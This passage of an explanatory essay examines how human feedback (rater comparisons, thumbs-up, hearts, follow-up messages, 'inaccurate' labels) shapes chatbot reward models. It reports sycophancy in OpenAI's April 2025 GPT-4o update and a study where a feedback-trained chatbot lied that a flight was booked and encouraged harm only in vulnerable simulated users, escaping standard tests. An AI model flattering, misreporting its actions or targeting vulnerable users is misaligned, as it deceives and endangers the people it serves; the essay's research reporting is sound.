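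Zhang and colleagues looked for causes of disagreement by reading disputed pairs. They counted a pair as disputed if raters chose different winners, leaving out cases where everyone had at most a slight preference. By this definition, 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2 were disputed. A dispute could have several causes. Differences in length were the most common, contributing to 38 per cent of the disputes they examined in MultiPref and 44 per cent in HelpSteer2. In one example, the two answers to a question about whether gold or silver makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Ambiguous prompts contributed to about a fifth of disputes in each dataset, and errors in the answers contributed to 14 per cent in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2.

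The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from people's individual preferences and not from rating mistakes. This is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the answers without asking the raters. If one answer is seven times as long as the other, length may look like the cause of a disagreement even when the dissenting rater wasn't paying attention. The three researchers who assigned the causes agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Asking the raters to judge the disputed pairs again would be a better test, since people who care about length should repeat their choice.

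The evidence about the meaning of words is more direct, because researchers changed the instructions. *BeaverTails* (2023), which presents a dataset of safety labels, reports that its 70 full-time raters and the researchers had different ideas of a "harmless" answer. They disagreed about whether an incorrect answer could be harmless and how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control. The researchers decided that their criteria had been too simple and revised them. Over two months, agreement in their quality checks rose from 60–70 per cent to 88–92 per cent.

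So at least some of the original disagreement was about what "harmless" meant. But the researchers also rejected batches of work with less than 90 per cent agreement, which gave raters a reason to match the checkers' answers even when they disagreed with them.

Small errors can also look like a difference in values when a form has many questions. Each DICES rater answered 16 safety questions about a conversation, and the researchers counted the rater's overall verdict as "unsafe" if any answer was "yes". Suppose a rater thinks a conversation is safe but has a 2 per cent chance of clicking "yes" by mistake on each question. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28 per cent, so two raters with identical views could often appear to disagree about safety. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to separate sincere differences of belief from errors and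 poor task design.

Differences in values are the hardest source of disagreement to establish, because a developer needs information about the raters as well as their labels. *GRASP* (2023), for example, tests whether raters in the DICES data disagree more with people from other groups than with people from their own. Random clicking is a poor explanation for that pattern, but even without it, raters may have sincere differences unrelated to age, gender or ethnicity.

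For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, and gave them no guidelines on what made an answer good. Before their conversations with AI models began, participants rated how important various qualities were in a model, from 0 to 100. They largely agreed that a model should be accurate, fluent and helpful. Average scores for these qualities were between 86 and 89, and most people's answers were fairly close to the average. Participants disagreed more about whether a model should reflect their own values. The average score for that was 54, with answers spread widely on both sides.

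Participants also rated answers differently when they had asked the same thing. In one cluster of prompts, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. The prompt can't explain the differences in their ratings, but each person saw answers from up to four of 21 models, so some of the differences may come from the answers themselves. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that reuses the data, few datasets allow even this comparison, because few link detailed profiles of raters to their choices.

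In the US sample, the most popular model had only about a 45 per cent chance of being someone's first choice when they saw it alongside three others picked at random. If people had chosen at random, the figure would be 25 per cent, so their tastes do overlap. But whichever model a company picked, most people would sometimes have preferred another.

### What a reward model learns from people who disagree

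RLHF normally combines all raters' labels into one score per answer. Comparisons don't record how much anyone benefits, so this score doesn't measure the average benefit to the raters.

Suppose that 60 per cent of people gain 1 unit of benefit from getting answer A instead of answer B, and 40 per cent lose 10. Everyone votes for the answer that is better for them, so A wins by 60 to 40, and the reward model gives it the higher score. The average effect of choosing A is

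0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4

If the loss is 1 instead of 10, the average effect becomes 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so A is now better on average. But the votes are still 60 to 40, so the reward model learns the same scores. Collecting more comparisons would not distinguish the two cases, because both produce the same labels.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in general in *Distributional Preference Learning*. *Hidden context* is their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they were following. When there is hidden context, no method can always use comparisons alone to recover the ranking by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

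Their example is a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback leads the chatbot to mention the grant less. This saves most users a little reading but may leave poorer students unaware that they can afford college.

They show that the reward model learns to rank answers by *Borda count*, which is how often people prefer an answer to the alternatives, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, in which every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, and a reward model that can fit any set of scores, so real training will only approximate the result.

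The Borda count picks the majority's choice when there are two answers, but with three it can pick an answer that the majority ranks below another. Suppose 60 people out of 100 rank the answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | People who prefer it to each alternative | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 (to B), 60 (to C) | 60 |
| B | 40 (to A), 100 (to C) | 70 |
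| C | 40 (to A), 0 (to B) | 20 |

B gets the highest score, although 60 out of 100 people prefer A to B. Nobody prefers C to B, but without C in the data, A would have scored highest and the chatbot would have learned to give A instead. A reward model's ranking can therefore depend on which other answers a developer happened to show people.

Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 people who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40, C's rises to 50, and A wins with 60. A paid rater who doesn't know which company the work is for has little reason to try this, but an organised group of users might.

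Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under some mild assumptions, the Borda count gives the same ranking as average benefit when people's reactions vary around the average in the same way for every answer. Reactions might vary in roughly the same way for two similar recipes that people like to slightly different degrees. They don't in the Pell Grant case, because the information matters enormously to a few people and hardly at all to the rest.

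It's also debatable whether developers should maximise average benefit. Doing so gives more influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge could be dangerous, and requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss. Asking for scores instead of comparisons would capture some of the missing information. PRISM used a slider partly for this reason, but Kirk and colleagues warn that two people may mean different things by the same score. A seven-point scale also leaves little room to distinguish an answer that is slightly annoying from one that might lose someone a place at college.

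A higher average can also hide losses to a minority. Kirk and colleagues simulated small groups choosing one model for everybody. When the group was 100 white Americans instead of 100 people from a representative sample, the chosen model tended to do better for the population as a whole but worse for people who were not white.

### Confident scores for disputed answers

Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models mostly don't give two answers similar scores when raters are divided over them. On the HelpSteer2 dataset, a model trained on the raters' combined scores put the two answers 1.57 points apart, on average, when raters agreed on which was better, and 1.34 points apart when some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. Training on every rater's individual label did not solve the problem.

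Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the size of the gap could identify disputed pairs. Given one disputed pair and one on which people agreed, the standard reward models picked out the disputed pair slightly less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers then trained models to predict a spread of scores for each answer, with a wide spread indicating disagreement. These models were right 58 to 65 per cent of the time, which is better than guessing but would still miss many disputes.

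Siththaranjan and colleagues had developed a similar method and tried it on Anthropic's 2022 data, for which some raters had been instructed to judge helpfulness and others harmlessness. The reward model normally isn't given these instructions, so they are hidden context. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of answers, one safe and the other produced by a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the jailbroken answer higher in 52 per cent of pairs, compared with 4 per cent for one trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25 per cent for one trained on both.

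They then trained a model on both sets of labels to predict a spread of scores for each answer, and judged the answer by the low end of its spread. An answer that some raters would love and others would reject now scored badly. The model scored the jailbroken answer higher 13 per cent of the time. It predicted which answer raters found more helpful with 66 per cent accuracy, compared with 68 per cent for the standard model. This cautious rule suits jailbreaks because the objection to those answers is serious. If applied to a dispute about jokes or politics, it could produce a chatbot that avoids anything a minority dislikes.

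### Training only on labels that raters agree on

Another response to disagreement is to have several people judge each pair and keep only the unanimous verdicts. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CharacterFlywheel*, while developing AI chat characters at Meta for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three raters judged each pair of replies, and the researchers trained reward models on different selections of the labels. They then measured how well each model predicted the choice of one of the three raters, picked at random, and how well it predicted the choice in pairs where all three agreed. The table gives the results for a reward model that scores each reply separately.

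| Labels used for training | Accuracy on single labels | Accuracy on unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| None from this experiment | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three labels for every pair | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label for every pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

The training added almost nothing when judged by single labels, but about four percentage points when judged by unanimous ones. A second kind of reward model, which reads both replies together, improved by 1.5 to 2.4 points on single labels and 5 to 5.8 points on unanimous ones.

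No model can predict every label when each comes from a single rater. When raters split two to one, a model that always picks the majority's choice will match a randomly chosen rater only two-thirds of the time. These unavoidable mismatches make improvements on the clear cases easy to miss, so Nie and colleagues recommend testing on unanimous labels. But such a test leaves out every pair on which people differ, so a model could do very well on it without reflecting a minority's tastes at all.

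Training on one random label per pair worked as well as training only on pairs with unanimous labels. Mistakes in different directions tend to cancel out over many pairs, so the model can still learn what raters have in common. The unanimous set was smaller because it left out every pair with a split vote, so the experiment shows that a developer gains little by discarding those pairs. It didn't test whether a unanimous label is more useful than a single one when the number of pairs is the same.

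The raters were judging how engaging a reply was, and Nie and colleagues warn that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. Using three raters will help if one of them carelessly misses a false claim. But if the claim is a common misconception, all three may approve it, and the developer would do better to pay one person to look it up.

An experiment with simulated robots, where performance could be checked against a true score, also found little benefit in selecting for agreement. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained a two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of video clips. The researchers then trained the figure on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random. They measured its performance as a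 fraction of that of a figure trained directly on the true score.

| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 that people agreed on most | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 that people agreed on least | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Training on the most disputed pairs gave the worst results, so agreement was somewhat informative. But training on randomly chosen pairs gave better results for standing and walking than training on the most agreed-upon pairs, and the difference for running was within the normal variation between training runs. One possible reason is that people agree most readily when one clip is obviously better, and a system learns little about finer distinctions from those pairs.

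Agreement between raters also rose as the figure improved, from a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.1 in the first round of feedback to 0.45 in the last. Yet after the last round, figures trained on human labels fell behind those trained on labels computed from the true score. For standing, they reached 0.61 of the benchmark, compared with 0.96 for figures trained on computed labels. In the researchers' example of walking learned from human feedback, the figure has both feet off the ground, so it is running rather than walking.

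## What a thumbs-up measures

Chatbot users usually know what they need an answer for, while paid raters often have to guess. This makes users' reactions attractive to developers, who also get them free and in large numbers. But users nearly always ignore the feedback buttons, whereas raters have to judge every answer they are shown.

### Two events behind one click

A thumbs-up takes two events. The user decides to react at all, and then reacts positively. As probabilities:

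P(thumbs-up) = P(reacts) × P(positive, given a reaction)

Suppose a chatbot gives 20,000 equally correct replies, half of them plain and half ending with a warm sign-off such as "You've got this!"

| | Plain replies | Warm sign-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | 100 (1% of replies) | 300 (3% of replies) |
| Thumbs-up | 80 (80% of reactions) | 270 (90% of reactions) |
| Thumbs-down | 20 | 30 |
| No reaction | 9,900 | 9,700 |

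The warm replies get 3.4 times as many thumbs-up, mostly because users are three times as likely to react to them. When users do react, they are only slightly more likely to be positive about a warm reply. If 80 per cent of reactions had been positive for both kinds, the warm replies would still have received 240 thumbs-up and the others 80. The warm replies also get more thumbs-down, so a company that counted only complaints would conclude that the sign-offs had made things worse.

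The result also depends on how the developer handles answers that got no reaction. If the reward model is trained to predict whether an answer will get a thumbs-up, no reaction counts the same as a thumbs-down, and the model learns rates of 2.7 and 0.8 per cent. If the developer trains only on answers that drew a reaction, the rates are 90 and 80 per cent. This removes the difference in how often people react, but it assumes that the few who reacted felt the same as everyone else.

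Neither method measures correctness, which was identical by design. Satisfaction is also separate, because a satisfied user can leave no label, as when someone asks how to reset a router, follows the steps and closes the window. Lasting benefit is even harder to infer from a click. A user might give a furious resignation letter a thumbs-up, send it and regret it a month later.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings on conversations with Claude that had "disempowerment potential", meaning that they might weaken a person's judgement or control over their decisions. It compared the share of positive ratings for these conversations with the share for all conversations, and concluded that users rate the potentially disempowering ones favourably, at least in the short term. The ratings come only from people who clicked, but a developer training on thumbs would be learning from those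 same people.

### Who decides to react

People rarely rate replies, even when they use a tool for work. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, the developers sent about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6 per cent. The researchers attribute this to people having little reason to interrupt their work.

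The design of the screen also affects how much feedback users give. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, reviewed 32 AI products that ask for feedback and found that the controls were often hard to find and the wording unclear. A company that moves the thumbs icon to a more visible place will collect more thumbs-up even if its answers are no better.

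People with strong feelings are also over-represented in feedback. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) warns that satisfied and dissatisfied users click a feedback button more often than neutral ones. Asking users directly only partly solves this, because a request gets feedback from some who would have stayed silent but annoys others.

### Meta trains a chatbot to earn hearts

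The most detailed public account of training on users' clicks comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used heart reactions to the Meta AI chatbot's messages. To leave one, a user presses and holds a message and picks the heart. About 0.1 per cent of the chatbot's messages got one.

The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave them were more likely to return, meaning that they were still active between 8 and 14 days after their first day. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of returning. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5 per cent higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7 per cent lower odds. The effect is small: if half of users would otherwise return, 8 per cent higher odds raises that to about 52 per cent. It is also only a correlation, although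 the researchers controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day. People who enjoy chatting with an AI may both give more hearts and return more often, in which case getting somebody else to give a heart would not make that person return.

The team then trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They raised the share of examples with hearts to 10 per cent, about a hundred times the natural rate, so that the model had enough to learn from. Every answer without a heart counted as a zero, even if it had solved the user's problem.

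The reward model predicted hearts very well. The researchers scored ten versions of the chatbot on their answers to the same 10,000 prompts, and compared each version's average score with the change in how often real users gave hearts when they tried it. The correlation was 0.95, but it does not show what a heart measures. Also, none of the ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, and a score can become less informative once a system is trained to raise it.

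Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight their reward gave to predicted hearts. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
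| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent rise is small in absolute terms, from 1,000 hearts per million answers to about 1,280. The chatbot's manner changed for everyone in that group, including the great majority who never gave a heart.

The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on comparisons, so only differences between scores are meaningful, not the losses of 4 and 16 per cent that Han and colleagues report. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the drop of 0.25 means that the original version's answer would win about 56 per cent of comparisons against the most heart-seeking version's. The drop of 0.07 means it would win about 52 per cent against the version with the smaller heart weight. The smaller weight therefore reduced helpfulness only slightly on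 this measure, though safety violations rose about as much as with the larger one.

The answers changed mainly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped with the refusals, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to offset the problem.

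With the largest heart weight, the chatbot also began to overuse phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" and sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one in the training data. The end of a conversation prompted both the farewell and the heart, but the reward model learned only that the two occurred together. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

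A less serious limitation of thumbs and hearts is that each concerns a single answer, so the developer never sees which of two answers the user would have preferred. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and kept one answer from each pair, labelled as chosen or rejected. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3 per cent less accurate at predicting raters' choices than one trained on the pairs. However, every answer in the test had a label, so the test did not measure what happens when 999 answers in 1,000 get no reaction.

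### Why Meta kept thumbs out of direct training for its characters

Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict whether users of Meta's AI chat characters would give a heart, thumbs-up, thumbs-down or written feedback, and whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They found four problems with using these predictions to reward a chatbot.

The first is delay. If a user asks for a holiday plan and the chatbot asks about their budget, the user answers and saves the thumbs-up for the finished plan. A model trained on these clicks learns to give a wordy answer instead of asking a useful question. The second is that users tend to click at the end of a conversation, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so the model learns to favour flattery. Hearts had caused much the same problem in the other Meta project.

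Thirdly, the balance of positive and negative reactions varies between uses. Suppose 95 per cent of reactions to romantic role-play are positive, but only 60 per cent of reactions to generated images. A model can then predict reactions fairly well by recognising the type of conversation, without judging the answer. Finally, the models gave too much weight to earlier turns. A user who has enjoyed the previous ten minutes may give a thumbs-up to a mediocre reply, and the rating is then credited to that reply.

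The team found another reason for caution in version 12 of the characters. Before each release, they measured how often a reward model rated the new version's answers above the old one's. Successful versions usually won between 50 and 65 per cent of the time. Version 12 won 70.7 per cent on conversations from users, but only 43.7 per cent on conversations from internal testing. In a seven-day test on a sample of users, the measure of how widely people engaged barely changed (+0.05 per cent), and the measure of how much those people engaged fell by 2.9 per cent.

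The reward model had learned from paid raters' comparisons, so version 12 isn't evidence that thumbs in particular are misleading. With any learned score, a chatbot can score higher while real people use it less. After version 12, the team treated a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning sign.

Meta still uses users' reactions in a limited way. The team has a chatbot write several answers to the same prompt, ranks them, and uses the best one as an example for the next version to imitate. The ranking depends partly on predictions of whether the user will give a thumbs-up and whether they will continue, but these predictions are not rewards in reinforcement learning. The ranking can only choose among answers that an existing model has written, which makes anything like the endless goodbyes less likely.

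### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update that came partly from training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the new version of GPT-4o on 24 April and finished the next day. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

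The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It had also changed the use of memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This could happen even if the primary reward has no fault. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.3 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher, 0.86 to 0.66, if the thumbs reward makes up 20 per cent of the total, but the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65, if it makes up 50 per cent. A primary reward from paid raters would not necessarily favour honesty so clearly, since raters also somewhat prefer answers that agree with them.

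OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers, and their usage. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy. It went with the favourable figures over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

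The user test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured whether people liked the answers at the time, and part of the training had already rewarded such answers. A chatbot that had learned to flatter would do well in both training and the test. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

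OpenAI's account does not establish that thumbs caused the episode. The company says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and likely amplified the shift, but it also says that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. To isolate the effect of the thumbs, OpenAI would have to train the same update without them and compare the two versions, and it does not describe doing so.

### What training could do with a few vulnerable users

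*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how far a chatbot might go to win approval. Other AI models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The chatbot was a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the test conversations at the start.

In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted the error. After a few rounds of training, it learned to say the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted encouragement.

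The most worrying result came when Williams and colleagues made only 2 per cent of the simulated therapy users vulnerable, meaning that those users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement and still gave everyone else suitable advice.

Suppose that 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, and that encouragement gains one point of reward from each of them and loses one from anybody else. A chatbot that encouraged everyone would average 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 points, so training would reduce this behaviour. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart would encourage only the vulnerable users and gain 0.02 points on average. The gain is tiny, but the other 98 per cent of users don't offset it because they never see the behaviour.

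The usual remedies only partly worked. Mixing in standard safety data did little to improve the therapy conversations, even when it made up three-quarters of the training material. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations before training helped more. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Common tests for sycophancy and toxicity often detected no change, and they detected none when 2 per cent of users were vulnerable.

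No real people took part in the study, and the researchers describe one of its four settings as unrealistic. They argue that these limitations matter less than they seem to, because the effect needs only a few users who reward bad behaviour and some clue to who they are. The clue did not have to describe the user as gullible. The study therefore gives good reason to expect targeting where such users exist, but a company can't use it to estimate how many of its own users are like this.

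### Reading the user's next message

Most users never click on a thumb, but many write another message, which may show what they thought of the last answer. In the Google study, an AI model found positive or negative feeling in about 8 per cent of developers' messages (7 per cent negative and 1 per cent positive), more than 13 times the share of replies with a thumb. The model agreed with two researchers' hand labels 75 per cent of the time on a sample of messages. Nam and colleagues note that this method still measures the user's perception, and a developer may be pleased with code that is subtly wrong.

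Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, sorted users' messages from WildChat, a collection of over a million real conversations with ChatGPT. In about 26.5 per cent of messages, users tried the same request again with some feedback, such as asking for more detail. Only 1.25 per cent expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83 per cent of messages were retries of this kind.

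People who get what they need tend to leave, so those still typing after five turns are disproportionately people with a problem. These figures therefore don't mean that most answers failed. Google's developers likewise had longer conversations when they were unhappy, about 10 turns compared with 6 when they were happy. Meta's characters are meant for entertainment, and its team took a continued conversation as a good sign. Whether another message is a good sign depends on what people are using the chatbot for.

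A follow-up message has a big advantage over a thumb because it often explains what was wrong. Jin and colleagues had a model revise its earlier answer based on the user's message, then treated the revision as better than the original. This turns ordinary conversation into comparisons like those from raters. They discarded revisions that a reward model scored below the original, and found this filtering essential.

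They also tested the method on mathematics, with simulated users who pointed to the faulty step in a solution but did not correct it. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent. People had already checked the steps, so the complaints were about real errors, which may not be true of ordinary users' complaints.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the revision. They show the model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each token in the answer it had already given:

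signal = ln [P(token, knowing the next message) / P(token, not knowing it)]

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. Suppose the model gave the word after "YES" a probability of 0.6 originally and 0.06 once the complaint is added to its input. The signal is ln(0.06/0.6) ≈ −2.3, so training makes that word less likely. If the user had instead changed the subject and asked for 27 times 4, the probabilities would barely have changed and the model would have learned almost nothing.

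An 8-billion-parameter model improved on all five main tests after training on 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen because they contained feedback. Its score for following instructions, for example, rose from 83.9 to 85.0 per cent. A smaller model improved on only two of the five tests, and its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8 per cent. When the larger model was trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, its gains were smaller and its score on the hard prompts fell slightly.

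The method depends on the user being right, or on the model detecting when they aren't. Yao and colleagues found that trained models sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user objects to it. When that happens, the method makes the correct answer less likely next time. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method alone cannot distinguish a well-meant correction from an attempt to steer the model towards harmful behaviour.

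Praise has the same weakness. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that the requests behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than average. When they read examples, they saw users praising a model for not refusing improper requests. Some used praise to encourage the model as they tried to get round its safety training.

Liu and colleagues also found that a complaint doesn't always help a model improve. They had a stronger model rewrite disappointing answers, either with or without seeing the user's complaint, and trained smaller models on the results. On a test of short questions, one small model, Vicuna-7B, scored 6.86 when trained on rewrites based on the complaints in WildChat and 6.38 when trained on rewrites made without them. On a test of longer, more detailed requests, it scored 23.4 with the complaints and 28.0 without them. They suggest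 that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

Politeness can also make feedback misleading, because a user who says "thanks anyway" and gives up can look satisfied. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, and learning nothing from unclear reactions. It suggests that actions may be easier to interpret than words, since a shopper who has politely given up doesn't buy anything. Some consequences appear later, such as a returned item or a cancelled booking. In the simulated booking task, the chatbot lied to the customer that the flight was booked. Checking for a valid ticket would have exposed the lie, even if the customer was pleased at the time.

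### When a click is good evidence

Users know things that no rater can. Somebody who asks for a short speech for their sister's wedding knows the sister, the guests and how short the speech should be. Even in its account of the failed update, OpenAI defends the thumbs signal, saying that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". Users also bring a wide range of problems. Jin and colleagues found that requests in WildChat varied more than those in two well-known datasets from paid raters.

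A thumbs-down is especially useful for finding faults. If 20 people object to replies about train times, a developer can read the replies and may discover that the chatbot is using an old timetable. It doesn't matter that the 20 are unrepresentative, because the fault is there whether or not other users complained. (A complaint that an answer is false needs checking, of course.)

A thumbs-down is a weaker sign of whether a person is satisfied overall. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) compared comments in two software surveys with the same people's satisfaction scores. Positive comments went with high satisfaction, but negative comments were a poor sign of low satisfaction. People who liked the product still reported specific annoyances, probably hoping somebody would fix them.

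Estimating how many users are satisfied requires knowing something about those who stay silent. In the earlier example, the 10,000 plain replies drew 80 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. Even if every click was sincere, the share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 0.8 per cent, if all the silent users were unhappy, to 99.8 per cent, if they were all satisfied. Suppose the company instead asked 1,000 randomly chosen users whether the answer had helped, and 600 replied, 510 of them saying yes. The share of all 1,000 who would say yes must then be between 51 and 91 per cent. That range is still wide, but the company would know that most of the people it asked would say the answer had helped.

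## What an "inaccurate" label measures

An "inaccurate" label is more specific than a thumbs-down, but people can choose it without believing that anything in the answer is false. Paid raters select it as a category on a form, and users pick it from the menu of reasons that often follows a thumbs-down. Frik and colleagues found that whenever an AI product offered such a menu, the menu included problems with quality, such as accuracy, relevance or tone.

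### Six reasons for one tag

Suppose someone planning a trip to an island asks a chatbot about the ferry, and the answer includes three sentences:

- "Dogs travel free." This is true, but the answer cites no source and no website mentions it.
- "The last boat leaves at 18:40." The answer links to a timetable that gives this time, but the timetable is last year's. The last boat now leaves at 17:40.
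- "The company has never cancelled a Sunday sailing." This is true, and the linked company records confirm it, but Sunday sailings began only two weeks ago.

Somebody might mark a sentence as inaccurate for at least six reasons. The table shows which of them apply to each sentence.

| Reason for choosing "inaccurate" | Dogs travel free | Last boat at 18:40 | No cancelled Sunday sailings |
|---|---|---|---|
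| The statement is false | No | Yes | No |
| The rater found no source for it | Yes | No | No |
| Sources conflict | No | Yes, if the rater finds both timetables | No |
| The cited source does not support it | No source cited | No | No |
| The rater doubts it | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| The user dislikes it | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |

Only the sentence about the last boat is false, and a rater who checks it against its link will not label it inaccurate. The sentence about Sunday sailings could easily mislead a traveller, but none of the first four reasons applies to it.

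The departure time needs correcting, while the sentence about dogs needs a source or a suggestion to check with the company. If the developer receives both complaints as "inaccurate", a reward model may learn to give lower scores to true but unsourced statements as well as false ones, and the chatbot may stop mentioning that dogs travel free.

The lack of a complaint doesn't show that anyone checked the answer. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 chatbot users. Some skipped checking when they were short of time, and one described looking over the general structure of an answer as "more of a gut check". Some also found it hard to explain why an answer was wrong, which makes a ready-made option like "inaccurate" convenient even when it doesn't quite fit.

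### What the menus offer

Companies often combine several of these meanings in their wording. In *How can I report incorrect or inaccurate answers?*, Gomez invites users of the AI search engine Perplexity to report misinformation and outdated information, but also repetition, lost context and ignored prompts. An answer can repeat itself or ignore part of the question without saying anything false.

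*Give feedback on responses*, by the software company MobileAction, lists "Incorrect or incomplete" as a single option in its AI assistant. Users can select only one reason, so someone who chooses it cannot also say that the answer was not what they asked for. Oracle documents a form with four choices: "Inaccurate", "Inappropriate", "Irrelevant" and "Other". A user who thinks a statement is true but unsupported would have to choose between "Inaccurate" and "Other".

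The large chatbot companies also collect complaints about accuracy through the general thumbs-down button. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* asks users to click it if they see a hallucination (an invented statement presented as fact) or anything else that isn't accurate. Users don't have to select a reason afterwards, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, so Google may receive a report of a false statement only as "Bad response". Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* suggests using the button when a response was "unhelpful". The form that follows has a menu of issue types and a box for what was "unsatisfying", according to Guideflow's *How to give negative feedback on a response in Claude.ai*.

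ChatGPT's feedback form was once organised around whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, according to *Constraining Participation* (2024). Honesty differs from accuracy, because a person can honestly repeat a departure time without knowing that it is outdated.

Choosing better words is difficult. When Frik and colleagues had eBay staff assess existing forms, the staff found "irrelevant" and "inaccurate" hard to tell apart. The researchers then tested their own form, with the option "Inaccurate or unrealistic", on 13 eBay users. Many of them thought "misleading" would apply more broadly than "unrealistic" and was more important. An option for misleading answers would fit the sentence about Sunday sailings, but people would probably disagree about it more often, because whether a true sentence misleads depends on what the reader already knows.

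### Supported and true

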